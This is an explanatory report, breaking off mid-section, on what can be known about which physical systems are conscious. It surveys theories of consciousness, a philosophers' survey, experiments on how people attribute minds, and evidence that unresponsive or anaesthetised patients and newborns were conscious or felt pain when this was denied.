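# Which physical systems are conscious? What can be known, and why intuition may miss unlikely candidates

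## What does it mean to ask whether a physical system is conscious?

To be conscious is to have experiences. A system is conscious whenever it feels, perceives, dreams or imagines, however dimly. Almost nobody disputes that adult humans are conscious. People disagree about fish and disagree more about insects, and most would say without much thought that trees, stars and companies have no experiences. Yet people, trees and stars are all made of matter that obeys the same physical laws, so there should be some reason why experience occurs in one arrangement of matter and not in another. Philosophers and scientists have proposed many such reasons but have not agreed on one, and they have no instrument that detects experience.

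In this report, a physical system is a *candidate* if somebody asks whether it is conscious, and an *unlikely candidate* if ordinary intuition dismisses it, as it does a nation, a star or a plant. We can't judge whether such a dismissal is right until we specify what "conscious" means, because the word has several meanings in English and some of them make the question trivial to answer.

### What the word picks out

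The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, argues that the usual ways of defining a word fail for consciousness. We cannot break the concept into agreed components, as we can break "rectangle" into four sides and right angles. We also cannot define consciousness by what it does, as we define a heart by its pumping, because what consciousness does (if anything) is disputed. Synonyms such as "qualia" do not help because they are just as hard to define.

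He therefore defines consciousness by example. His first list contains the pain of a headache, the taste of a drink, the look of black print on a white page, an imagined tune, sudden fear on the road and the contents of dreams. Seeing the red of a tomato also belongs on this list. His second list contains the growth of fingernails, the absorption of fats in the gut, and a person's knowledge that six times four is twenty-four while she is thinking about something else. A picture that an experimenter flashes for a few milliseconds and then masks also belongs on the second list, because the viewer has no visual experience of it, even if it later affects her behaviour. Consciousness is the most obvious feature that the items on the first list share and the items on the second lack.

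The brain takes in and uses the masked picture without any experience of it, so "conscious" cannot simply mean "processes information" or "responds to its surroundings". Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves the hard cases open. A snail would be conscious by definition if the word meant "sensitive to touch", and unconscious if it meant "able to describe one's own mental processes", but neither result would teach us anything about snails. He accepts the risk in his method that the examples on the first list may turn out to have nothing important in common.

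The other standard way to explain the idea comes from Thomas Nagel, who asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat. In Nagel's sense, a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. There is presumably something it is like to be a bat finding its way by echoes, though humans cannot imagine what. There is presumably nothing it is like to be a bowl of chicken soup, Schwitzgebel's contrasting example in *The Weirdness of the World*. Philosophers call consciousness in this sense *phenomenal consciousness*, to distinguish it from related things that are also called consciousness.

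In healthy adults, consciousness usually accompanies wakefulness, intelligence and self-awareness, so it is easy to confuse them. Dreamers have experiences while asleep, which shows that consciousness does not require wakefulness. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) find no logical reason why intelligence and consciousness should go together, although the two may turn out to be correlated. On their account, a creature that felt only the difference between things going well and things going badly would be conscious, and it could be very stupid. Self-awareness is awareness of oneself as the one having the experience. A system might build and consult a model of itself, but whether doing so felt like anything would still be an open question.

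Chandaria and colleagues also set aside what the philosopher Ned Block called *access consciousness*, which a system has when information is available to it for reasoning, speech and action. Some machines may already have this to a degree. Consciousness alone also doesn't make a system capable of suffering. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that, to suffer, a conscious system must also have bad states, sense that they are its own, and be unable to recognise them as mere representations.

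### Other minds

Each person experiences only her own consciousness directly and has to infer everyone else's. The *problem of other minds* is the problem of what justifies inferring that other people feel things and don't just move and talk as if they did.

The traditional answer is the *argument from analogy*. A woman burns her hand, feels pain and cries out. She then sees a man burn his hand and cry out. His hand, nerves and cry are like hers, so she concludes that he felt something like her pain between the burn and the cry. This looks like a poor induction, because it rests on a single observed case and she can never check the result. The best support for it is the extent of the likeness. The man shares her ancestry and anatomy, and he talks unprompted about aches and dreams that she recognises. It would be very odd if he were like her in all these ways but had no experience at all.

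Other people resemble us in both biology and behaviour, so we don't have to say which resemblance justifies calling them conscious. Other candidates may resemble us closely in only one of these respects. A rabbit has a mammal's brain but no language. Schwitzgebel compares it with an imaginary alien, the Sirian supersquid, whose brain is spread through a thousand tentacles, whose nerves carry light instead of electrochemical signals, and whose philosophers write eloquently about their emotions and dreams. He thinks that a materialist, someone who holds that everything is ultimately material, ought to grant consciousness to both, to the rabbit because its biology resembles ours and to the squid because its behaviour does. Each verdict is attractive on its own, but they rest on different resemblances, and accepting both means treating either resemblance as sufficient without the other.

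Block, as Chandaria and colleagues report, makes the general point that in humans a certain pattern of causes and effects always occurs together with the living tissue that carries it out. Human cases therefore cannot show whether experience depends on the pattern, the tissue or both. People who think the pattern matters will be more inclined to attribute consciousness to sophisticated machines, while those who think the tissue matters will be more inclined to attribute it to simple animals. The underlying difficulty is to tell which features of the human case are essential to consciousness and which are incidental. Henry Shevlin, one of Chandaria's co-authors, calls this the *Specificity Problem*.

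A system can also be made to resemble humans. Developers train language models to reproduce human conversation, and Chandaria and colleagues observe that such a system will talk about feelings whether or not it has any. The *report* of an experience, meaning any behaviour by which a being tells others about it, is therefore much weaker evidence from a language model than from the man with the burnt hand.

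The argument from analogy thus weakens as candidates become less like humans, because nobody knows which resemblances count. A plant is alive but has no neurons. A nation contains billions of neurons, all of them inside people. The argument does not settle whether either is conscious. A weak likeness leaves a candidate without this particular support, but concluding that it has no experience requires a further premise, such as that experience is rare in nature.

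### The hard problem and the mapping problem

People who ask for an explanation of consciousness may be asking either of two questions. The first is why the firing of neurons, or any other physical process, should feel like anything at all. David Chalmers named this the *hard problem* in 1995. The second is which physical organisation goes with which experience, so that one could work out from a full description of a system what, if anything, it feels. Chandaria and colleagues, following the philosopher David Bourget, call this the *mapping problem*.

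Someone could solve the mapping problem without solving the hard problem. Eighteenth-century experimenters sorted conductors from insulators long before anyone knew about electrons. Similarly, someone might establish that experience occurs wherever a certain kind of feedback occurs without knowing why. Whether a star is conscious is a mapping question, and a coarse one, since it concerns only whether any experience goes with that arrangement of matter, not what the experience is like.

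Chandaria and colleagues argue that thinkers with different views of the nature of reality can work on the mapping problem together. A physicalist, who thinks that experience depends wholly on physical facts, wants to know which facts those are, while a dualist who believes in laws connecting mind and matter wants to know the laws. Both need only assume that a system's make-up fixes its experience, or reliably predicts it, in a way that investigation can discover. Some philosophers reject that assumption. Epiphenomenalists hold that experience has no effects, so it would leave no traces to investigate, and mysterians hold that the link between matter and experience is real but beyond human understanding. Chandaria and colleagues set these views aside without claiming to refute them, because if either is true, nobody can find out which systems are conscious by examining them.

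This is a reasonable way to proceed, but the two problems are not quite as separate as they were for conductors. An eighteenth-century experimenter could test whether a new material conducted by touching it to a charged body. No such test exists for experience. Researchers can correlate brain activity with what people report, but to apply the result to a star, they need grounds for thinking that the property they found in brains is the one that matters for experience and doesn't just accompany it there. The best grounds would be some insight into why that property should bring experience with it, which is part of the hard problem.

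Metaphysics also affects the question. If all matter has experience, the answer to "is there any experience here?" is the same everywhere. Chandaria and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether a system has experience with some content, meaning some felt difference between one state and another. A rock is an unpromising candidate for that kind of experience, even if its ultimate substance is mental.

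### Where the theories disagree

Most theories of consciousness are proposed answers to the mapping problem. Chandaria and colleagues list forty-six positions, including metaphysical views and a few variants of their own. Seven are enough to show how widely the verdicts differ. Several of the seven are usually understood as forms of *functionalism*, the view that what a system's states do determines whether it is conscious, regardless of their *substrate*. The substrate is the physical material and structure in which the states occur.

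According to *global workspace theory*, many specialised processes run unconsciously and compete, and information becomes conscious when it wins and is broadcast to all of them at once. On this view, any system that shared information this way would be conscious, whether brain or machine, but a system whose parts never pooled their results would not.

Under the more demanding *higher-order theory*, a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. An animal that could not represent its own states would therefore react to light and injury without experiencing either.

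According to *recurrent processing theory*, consciousness requires only that signals return from later stages of sensory processing to earlier ones. It does not require broadcasting or self-description. Many animals might therefore be conscious, but a network that passed signals only forwards could not be, however intelligent its output.

Proponents of *integrated information theory* (IIT) conjecture that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects within a system (*Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, 2026). A quantity called phi measures how far that structure exceeds what the parts would have if separated. IIT treats its physical conditions for consciousness as both necessary and sufficient (*Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, 2024), so a small lifeless network could be conscious while a computer running a faithful simulation of a brain was not.

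*Biological naturalism* holds that consciousness depends on properties of living organisms. John Searle, its best-known defender, often pointed out that a computer simulation of a stomach digests nothing. On this view, conventional computers are not conscious, whatever they compute. Biopsychism, a more extreme view, holds that every living thing is conscious, including plants and bacteria.

*Panpsychism* is the view that experience is a basic feature of matter. On the usual version, even an electron has a little experience. Panpsychists still have to say which combinations of particles make up a single subject, so the view doesn't imply that a table or a nation has an experience of its own.

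*Illusionism* holds that phenomenal consciousness, as philosophers usually conceive it, only seems to exist. An illusionist can still ask which physical systems generate the impression of having it. A system with no representation of its own workings presumably does not.

Suppose a digital computer runs a program that broadcasts information from a central hub and keeps track of its own states. A global workspace theorist has good reason to call the computer conscious, and a higher-order theorist may well agree. A defender of IIT will probably say it isn't conscious because of how it is wired, and a biological naturalist will say the same regardless of the wiring. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel expects engineers to build systems soon that divide influential theories in this way. Observing more of the machine's behaviour would not settle the disagreement, because the parties can agree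 completely about what the machine does.

### What philosophers believe

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, 23 per cent of the 7,685 they invited, on a hundred questions. Most respondents were from the analytic tradition, and most did not specialise in consciousness. One question was which groups have some conscious members. It went to a random sixth of the respondents and to others who chose to answer extra questions, and about 1,090 people answered it.

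| Group | Accept or lean towards (%) | Reject or lean against (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult humans | 95.1 | 0.2 |
| Cats | 88.6 | 3.9 |
| Newborn babies | 84.3 | 4.9 |
| Fish | 65.3 | 14.7 |
| Future AI systems | 39.2 | 26.8 |
| Flies | 34.5 | 38.4 |
| Worms | 24.2 | 46.6 |
| Plants | 7.2 | 79.7 |
| Current AI systems | 3.4 | 82.4 |
| Particles | 2.0 | 89.1 |

As the right-hand column shows, respondents who did not accept an option did not necessarily reject it. Five per cent did not accept that adult humans are conscious, but only two respondents rejected it, and the rest gave some other answer. For flies and worms, more than a quarter of respondents took neither side. "Current AI systems" means those of autumn 2020, before recent chatbots made the question familiar.

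The figure for particles looks too low, given that 7.5 per cent of respondents favoured panpsychism on a separate question. *materialism remains the majority view but only just* (2021), a post on the blog Conscience and Consciousness, points out the apparent inconsistency. The two questions drew somewhat different sets of respondents, which may account for part of the gap. Respondents could also consistently favour panpsychism without holding that particles are conscious. Some philosophers in the panpsychist family credit particles only with ingredients of experience that are not yet experiences, and others hold that the universe as a whole is the fundamental conscious thing. No theory came near a majority. Functionalism led with 33 per cent, ahead of dualism with 22.

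Among the living things on the list, those more like an adult human generally received more support. The argument from analogy would produce the same order, and respondents may have used that argument, so the survey gives the order little independent support. Future AI systems fit the pattern less well. More philosophers accept that some of them would be conscious than accept that any flies are, although a fly has neurons and a body to keep alive. Bourget and Chalmers did not ask about nations or stars.

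## What leads people to see a mind in some things and not in others?

People usually judge at a glance that a dog is in pain or that a stone is not, without working through an argument from analogy. Psychologists have studied the cues they use since the 1940s. A judgement that something is conscious is an *attribution*. *Over-attribution* is crediting experience to a thing that has none, and *under-attribution* is denying it to a thing that has some.

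Most of the experiments study whether people think something has a mind. This judgement is broader than whether it is conscious, because it covers planning and intelligence as well as experience. The experiments also include no independent check on whose judgement is right. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) conclude that the existence of other minds is a matter of perception, because nobody has direct access to another mind. Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because whether an unresponsive patient is in pain doesn't depend on whether observers think she has a mind.

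### Shapes that chase and hide

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed the film twice and asked the women only to write down what happened. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, but at the end she called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the actions of living things, nearly always people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a woman arrives to meet a man but has another man with her, the men fight, and the couple get away.

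Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to treat the shapes as persons. All but one called the large triangle aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and half explained the fight as two men competing for a woman. Heider and Simmel traced these answers to details of the movement. The small triangle and the disc look like allies because they enter and leave together, and the disc looks frightened because it goes into the house while the triangles are colliding. A further 44 women watched the film backwards, and all but two still saw human actions, although their stories varied much more. But Heider and Simmel also asked them questions that invited human descriptions, such as what kind of person the big triangle was.

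The shapes had no faces or limbs, so movement can be enough to make people talk about wants and fears. The women may not have believed what they said, though. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chases" in their own list of scenes because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. Anyone can use such words to describe this kind of motion conveniently, without thinking that cardboard has feelings.

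### Experience and agency

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) studied what people mean when they judge that something has more or less of a mind. They collected 2,399 completed online surveys from 2,040 people about thirteen characters: seven living humans (including a fetus, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent), a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey covered one capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans. Respondents compared all 78 pairs of characters, marking on a five-point scale which of the two had more of that capacity.

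Two dimensions accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the characters' average scores across eighteen capacities. Gray and colleagues named them Experience, which covers capacities such as hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and Agency, which covers self-control, morality, memory and planning. Respondents gave God a great deal of Agency and little Experience. The dimensions also correlated with different moral judgements: Agency with how much punishment a character deserved for causing a death (0.82), and Experience with how painful it would be to harm the character (0.85).

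"Experience" here does not quite mean consciousness. One of the eighteen surveys was about consciousness, which Gray and colleagues explained to respondents as the capacity for "having experiences and being aware of things". The answers correlated almost equally with both dimensions, at 0.71 with Experience and 0.69 with Agency, so when ordinary people rate how conscious something is, they may be rating partly how well it thinks. Respondents also ranked characters against one another and never had to say whether a given character felt anything at all, so a low rank for the frog does not mean that anyone thought frogs were unconscious.

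The number of dimensions is also in dispute. Bownds (2017) reports on his blog that another team reproduced the two-dimensional result, but then found three components in four studies of their own. They called these components body, heart and mind, and each included some Experience items and some Agency items. Thirteen characters are a small sample for studying how people think about minds, and the choice of characters and questions probably affects the result. It is safer to conclude only that people do not treat "having a mind" as a single quantity, and that they may see a thing as clever without seeing it as able to feel.

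### Minds that move at a human pace

In a time-lapse film, a climbing plant can seem to grope for something to hold. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested in the 1990s that people see minds most readily in things that move at human speed. *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007) reports four experiments that tested this idea.

The first study surveyed 240 students and pedestrians. Each person rated about ten familiar things by marking one line to show how fast the thing moves and another, 115 millimetres long, to show how definitely it appears to have a mind. Humans averaged 108 for mind, a Venus flytrap 32, a vine 18, a sunflower 11 and a rock 6. The further from human speed people rated something, the less mind they tended to attribute to it, with correlations averaging between −0.44 and −0.63 in the three groups of respondents. Among animals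 alone, mind ratings rose with speed and then fell, and brain weight did not predict them. This result could easily have another cause, because the dogs, wolves and horses that move at roughly our pace are also large, familiar mammals, while houseflies and turtles are not.

To avoid the influence of such prior beliefs, Morewedge and colleagues showed the same objects moving at different speeds. Their 63 student participants watched nine short films of robots, plastic action figures and moving shapes. The medium version of each film matched the rhythm of human walking, the slow version ran at between 7 and 45 per cent of that speed, and the fast version ran at two and a half to eight times it. The students rated how conscious and intelligent each thing seemed, how intentional its behaviour seemed and how much it seemed to think about what it was doing. The combined ratings were highest at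 human speed and lowest for the fast films. However, the films differed in more than speed, because slowing them down could make the motion jerky and the slow ones lasted 88 seconds on average, compared with three seconds for the fast ones.

The next films showed real people walking down a street in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at roughly half the normal pace, the normal pace, or one and a half times the normal pace. The 49 students who watched them gave the normal-pace walkers the highest scores for competence, intelligence, smartness and having a mind. The pattern held when Morewedge and colleagues counted only the first film each student saw, so it did not come merely from comparing one walker with another.

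In the last experiment, 94 students watched a cartoon in which a purple blob oozes down a street and eats a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob moved at the same speed in every version, but the people in the background moved more slowly than the blob, at its pace, or faster. Students rated the blob as having the most mind when it kept pace with the people. This is the most informative of the four experiments, because neither the length of the film nor the smoothness of the motion can explain the result, but its evidence is also the weakest. The test statistic for this peak in the ratings was 3.85, a little below the roughly 3.95 required to pass the usual five per cent threshold with a sample of this size, and the effect accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

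Morewedge and colleagues offer two reasons why people might have such a bias. Reading a mind is useful with a creature that one might catch, escape or imitate, but it helps little with something that is slow enough to avoid easily or too fast to avoid at all. People also use themselves as the standard when they think about other minds, so a thing that moves as they do seems more like them.

### Do people see less mind, or just like it less?

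No student who watched the street films can seriously have doubted that the slow walkers were conscious, so the lower ratings must have reflected some other judgement. In *Timescale Halo*, Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) suspected a *halo effect*, in which a general liking for someone colours judgements about particular traits. Preston had also worked on the original experiments. Intelligence and competence are desirable, so a person who makes a poor impression will score low on them. Being deceptive or irritable also takes a mind, but a poor impression should raise those scores.

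Hernandez and colleagues therefore showed the same street films to 51 students and asked about eleven mental capacities, three of them undesirable. If people really see more mind in average-speed walkers, ratings of both the desirable and the undesirable capacities should peak at average speed. The mean ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

| Capacity | Slow walker | Average walker | Fast walker |
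|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable capacities together | 4.22 | 4.89 | 4.68 |
| Undesirable capacities together | 4.67 | 4.34 | 4.69 |
| "Conscious" on its own | 5.16 | 5.24 | 5.22 |

Ratings of the undesirable capacities dipped at the speeds where ratings of the desirable ones peaked, as the halo explanation requires. A second study, with 96 students and a more balanced list of traits, found the same pattern. The students' overall feeling towards the walker accounted statistically for 22 per cent of the link between unusual speed and the desirable traits, and for 63 per cent of the link with the undesirable ones. Zhuzha (2011) adds to the doubt in an undergraduate thesis, *Attributing Mind to Others*. She could not reproduce the timescale bias when the walkers kept within the normal range of human speeds, though her participants did attribute more mind to people they liked and thought similar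 to themselves.

The bottom row of the table, which covers consciousness, is nearly flat. Speed changed how planful and warm the walkers seemed but hardly changed how conscious they seemed, which makes it harder to explain our dismissal of trees by their slowness. Still, as Hernandez and colleagues point out, they tested only human targets, and a halo effect in ratings of pedestrians need not explain the ratings of robots or the blob. For those cases, where doubt about consciousness is possible, the experimental evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from 157 students and from scores that combine consciousness with three other ratings. It also covers a narrow range of speeds. The slowest film ran at about a fourteenth of human pace, whereas a tree takes years to do anything noticeable and a star takes millions of years.

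### Eyes, responses and the needs of the onlooker

*The Folk Psychology of Consciousness* (Arico, Fiala and colleagues, 2011) proposes an "agency model" in which a few simple features, such as eyes, distinctive motion and interactive behaviour, automatically dispose an onlooker to attribute conscious states. The onlooker can overrule this disposition after reflection, but doing so takes effort and so should take time. Arico and colleagues asked people to decide, as fast as they could, whether insects, plants, artefacts and other things had various mental properties. Participants attributed conscious states only to the kinds of thing that typically have these features, and they were slower to deny conscious states to those things than to others.

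We would expect a delay if people had to suppress an automatic "yes" before each "no". The delay is not decisive evidence of this, since people may simply take longer over harder questions, and most people find it harder to say whether an ant feels pain than whether a spoon does. The list of cues is still plausible, but it includes nothing about the brain, which is the focus of most scientific theories of consciousness.

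In the agency model, the cues are in the object. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo gave more weight to the onlooker in their 2007 theory of anthropomorphism. People know more about humans than about anything else, so they rely on that knowledge when an object reminds them of a human or when they lack better information. They also want to understand and control their surroundings, and treating a puzzling object as an agent gives them a way to predict it. They want company too, so a lonely person has more reason to find a companion in a pet or a machine.

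The wish for control can lead people to see a mind in a car. According to *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010), a car that responds predictably seems mindless, but one that lurches forward when the driver brakes may seem to have a mind of its own. People rely most on mental explanations when another task is taking up their attention and they can't work out a fuller account of the causes. A faulty brake does not make a car more likely to be conscious, so the driver's impression of a mind can change even though the car's inner life, if any, presumably has not.

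Waytz (2010) notes that engineers use anthropomorphism to make technology easier to use, and that computer scientists look for robots that might relieve loneliness. Current chatbots have no eyes and do not move, but they respond to whatever the user types, and interaction is one of the triggers for seeing a mind in the agency model. If a user senses that somebody is there, that impression comes from trained conversation and is no better evidence of a mind than the conversation itself.

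### Companies and an enchanted chair

Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz tested whether people attribute mental states to groups, which have no eyes of their own and act only through their members, and if so, which states. *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, by Sytsma and Machery, describes and criticises the experiments. Knobe and Prinz asked people to rate how sentences about a fictional company, Acme Corp., sounded on a scale from 1 (weird) to 7 (natural). Sentences in which Acme believes, intends, wants, knows or decides something received average ratings between 5.2 and 6.6, while those in which it experiences something, such as great joy or excruciating pain, averaged between 2.1 and 4.7.

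The word "feeling" seemed to make the difference. People gave 6.1 to the statement that Acme regrets its recent decision but 2.8 to the statement that it is feeling regret. Knobe concluded in Scientific American that people will apply some psychological concepts to corporations but will not suppose that corporations are capable of phenomenal consciousness. People do seem willing to attribute feelings to something with an unfamiliar body. When Knobe and Prinz described a chair to which a sorceress had given a mind, and asked whether it could feel happy or sad, the average answer was 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for Acme. They inferred that people may object specifically to a subject made up of other subjects.

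Sytsma and Machery think there is a simpler explanation. A corporation cannot smile, sob or clutch its head, and people may find it odd to call something joyful or in agony if it can't behave that way. The chair can at least complain. To show that people are sensitive to such differences, they asked 22 students about Acme's behaviour. Sentences such as "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" averaged between 1.2 and 2.0, while sentences about suing a rival or building a factory averaged between 6.2 and 6.7. The gap was about as large as the one between sentences about Acme's feelings and sentences about its beliefs. Knobe and Prinz's design cannot rule out that behaviour explains their original result, though this study does not prove that it does.

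Their test of the word "feeling" also has a flaw. The sentences without "feeling" gave a reason ("is upset about the court's recent ruling"), but the matching sentences with it did not ("is feeling upset"), which may be why they sounded odd. Later experimenters compared "Microsoft is feeling depressed" with "Microsoft is depressed" and found no significant difference.

Culture may matter too. In unpublished work, Michael Bruno, Bryce Huebner and Hagop Sarkissian found the same general reluctance in Hong Kong, but the gap between attributions to groups and to individuals was smaller there than among Americans. It is also unclear what participants meant by their high ratings. "Acme wants to change its image" may be shorthand for what its directors want, in which case the speaker has not attributed a mind to the company. So the experiments do not establish that people have considered group consciousness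 and rejected it, and the philosophical arguments about it need to be assessed separately.

### What follows for unlikely candidates

If a star were conscious, it would still have no eyes, change too slowly for anyone to notice, and not answer when spoken to, so people would dismiss the idea that it has a mind just as they do now. An intuition is evidence only to the extent that people would be less likely to have it if it were false. The intuition that stars aren't conscious is therefore almost no evidence that they aren't.

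Suppose, for illustration, that people would dismiss the idea that a star is conscious 99% of the time if it were unconscious and 98% of the time if it were conscious. By Bayes' rule, learning that people dismiss the idea multiplies the odds against the star being conscious by 99/98, or about 1.01. Their dismissal should therefore barely change the odds one gives, whatever those odds were beforehand.

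Defenders of intuition can reply that the cues are not arbitrary. Things that have eyes, move by themselves and respond to their surroundings are mostly animals, and animals include all the beings that most people confidently call conscious. This is a reason to give intuition some weight about dogs and fish, but it gives little support to intuitions about stars or nations. The cues may distinguish animals from furniture quite well and still be useless for detecting a conscious thing that lacks them, because such a thing would seem as mindless as furniture does.

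The way people describe unlikely candidates may make this worse. In *The Thought Experiments Are Rigged*, Adleberg argues that someone who understands a system as a mechanism is unlikely to also understand it as an agent, so a thought experiment that spells out the mechanism biases people against judging the system conscious. Most of us know stars and plants through mechanistic descriptions, such as fusion and plasma or cells and sap. Describing a brain as ions crossing membranes gives no impression of a mind either, even though we know that we have minds.

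The experiments give equally little support to the claim that stars and plants are conscious. A time-lapse film can make a vine seem to want the trellis, but it changes only the viewer's impression, which is no better as evidence about the vine than the viewer's earlier indifference was. A bias against slow or faceless things removes one reason for denying that they have experiences, but it doesn't raise the probability that any of them does. Other reasons for denying it may remain, and some may be strong. For example, someone who thinks that experience requires a nervous system has a reason to deny it to stars however they look to her, though she has to defend that requirement.

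## Have outward signs missed conscious beings before?

Doctors and scientists have several times denied that a being was conscious or could feel pain, and later changed their minds. They had usually based the denial on something the being lacked, such as an answer to a question, a memory of an operation or a particular part of the brain. Their mistakes help show how much we can infer about a candidate's experience from its silence.

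### Patients who cannot answer

A patient in a *vegetative state* sleeps, wakes and opens her eyes, but does nothing that looks deliberate. Doctors test such patients at the bedside by asking them to do simple things, such as look up or squeeze a hand, and traditionally concluded that a patient who never obeyed was unaware. But she may also fail to obey because she cannot control her muscles. In Scientific American's *Brain scan allows unconscious patient to communicate*, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen called the vegetative state "a diagnosis made on lack of evidence".

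Owen and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, asked one of these patients, a 23-year-old woman, to imagine playing tennis or walking through her house. They scanned her with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. In healthy people, the first task activates an area that helps to plan movement, and the second activates areas used in finding one's way. The woman's brain showed the same two patterns. Discover's *Scans unlock hidden life in vegetative brains* describes a follow-up experiment in which a man who had made no intelligible response for five years answered questions such as whether he had a brother. He pictured tennis for one answer and his house for the other.

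Critics objected that the word "tennis" might trigger the activity without the patient understanding or intending anything. Brains do process speech without any sign of awareness, and *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* puts patients who show only that response in a separate category. But Owen's patient kept up the activity for about thirty seconds at a time, until she heard an instruction to rest. The man's answers are even harder to explain as automatic reactions, because the word "brother" does not determine which scene to imagine.

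A more philosophical doubt is that following a command shows only access consciousness, in Block's sense. Someone who thinks access consciousness can occur without experience can accept the scans and still ask whether the patient feels anything. But the same doubt applies to a patient who squeezes a doctor's hand when asked. The scan provides the same kind of evidence for an unresponsive patient as the squeeze does for a responsive one, and few people doubt that the responsive one has experiences.

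*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combines results from six centres on 241 patients who did not obey commands at the bedside. Researchers tested these patients with fMRI, electrodes on the scalp (EEG), or both, and 60 of them (25 per cent) followed a command on at least one test. Neurologists call this combination of a responsive brain and an unresponsive body *cognitive motor dissociation*.

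*Can she hear me?*, a later paper on what such patients may suffer, gives the proportion as up to one in four of those diagnosed as vegetative. That is a little high, because the 241 patients included people in a "minimally conscious state minus", who already show some signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The published percentages imply that about 28 of the roughly 140 patients diagnosed as comatose or vegetative, or one in five, followed commands.

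The tests also miss conscious patients. Among 112 patients who obeyed commands at the bedside, only 43 (38 per cent) responded on fMRI or EEG. Imagining tennis on request for several minutes takes memory and attention that an injured brain may lack, so a negative result is poor evidence that a patient is unaware.

The positive results also need caution. The rate of cognitive motor dissociation ranged from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, which used different methods and recruited different patients. Agreement between the two techniques on who was responding was barely better than chance, with a kappa coefficient between 0.02 and 0.04 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness may fluctuate between tests or that the tests measure different abilities. False positives would also lower agreement, although the centres chose strict thresholds to avoid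 them. The 25 per cent is therefore a rough figure for patients who reached specialised centres. But it would take a great many false positives to account for all of these cases, and they would not explain the man who answered questions.

### Awake under anaesthesia

During many operations, anaesthetists give a drug that paralyses the muscles along with drugs meant to remove consciousness. If the patient wakes up, she cannot move or speak. Anaesthetists can ask her afterwards whether she was awake, but she may have forgotten.

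The *isolated forearm technique*, which the anaesthetist Michael Tunstall introduced in the 1970s, avoids both problems. The anaesthetist first inflates a cuff on one arm to stop the blood flow and then injects the paralysing drug (Pandit, 2025, *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*). The drug never reaches that hand, so the patient can still move it if she hears a request to.

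*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) used the technique on 260 adults just after the anaesthetist had inserted a breathing tube. Twelve of them (4.6 per cent) moved the hand on command, and five of the twelve squeezed again to report pain. None of the 253 patients the researchers later questioned remembered anything. A second study, *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, found that 37 of 338 patients (11 per cent) responded, with a higher rate among women (13 per cent) than men (6 per cent). According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (2022), nearly half of those who responded confirmed that they were in pain, and again nobody remembered the commands.

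A large British audit, which Pandit cites, put accidental awareness at about one in 8,000 operations with a paralysing drug. The 4.6 per cent figure is more than three hundred times as high. The audit relied on patients to report memories, but none of the responders in either forearm study had any. A patient's failure to remember is therefore almost no evidence that she was unconscious.

In the study of young adults, the researchers also spoke nonsense sentences to check whether the hand movements were a sign of consciousness or a reaction to any speech. Thirteen patients responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and four did the reverse. This suggests that at least some patients understood the command, but the difference was only just significant at the usual five per cent level, and the four who responded only to nonsense show that a hand movement is not always a response to a command.

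Pandit has a different worry, which is that patients with a free hand seldom use it to get the surgeon's attention and move it mainly when somebody speaks to them. In two trials with 300 patients who had similarly light anaesthesia but no paralysing drug, nobody moved on command, though unparalysed patients often jerk or grimace during surgery. He proposes that paralysis itself rouses the brain, because the brain becomes more active when it sends an instruction to move and receives no sign that the body has moved. He admits that he fitted this theory to existing observations and that it does not yet yield a testable prediction. He also declines to say whether the hand movements are voluntary or conscious. Even if he is right, the many patients who are fully paralysed during surgery would be aroused too.

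A person can also have experiences without responding to anything outside her. In *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, researchers gave healthy men an anaesthetic until they stopped responding, then woke them and immediately asked what had been going through their minds. Most described experiences, such as dreams, that did not come from their surroundings. In *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, the proportion who reported such experiences depended on the drug: 4 of the 11 people interviewed after propofol, 5 of 11 after sevoflurane and 15 of 18 after dexmedetomidine. Some of these dreams may have begun only as the volunteers woke up, but probably not all of them.

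### Operations on newborn babies

Newborn babies in pain cry, grimace and pull away, but doctors used to discount these signs. *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus* (Anand and Hickey, 1988; first published 1987) lists the reasons. Early researchers thought that babies' reactions did not involve the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Babies also seemed unlikely to remember pain, and their nerves had not fully developed myelin, the fatty covering that speeds up signals.

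*Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a report from the 1980s on newborns who had an operation to close a blood vessel near the heart. Seventy-seven per cent of them were given only a muscle relaxant, or a muscle relaxant with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. The muscle relaxant would have stopped them from struggling.

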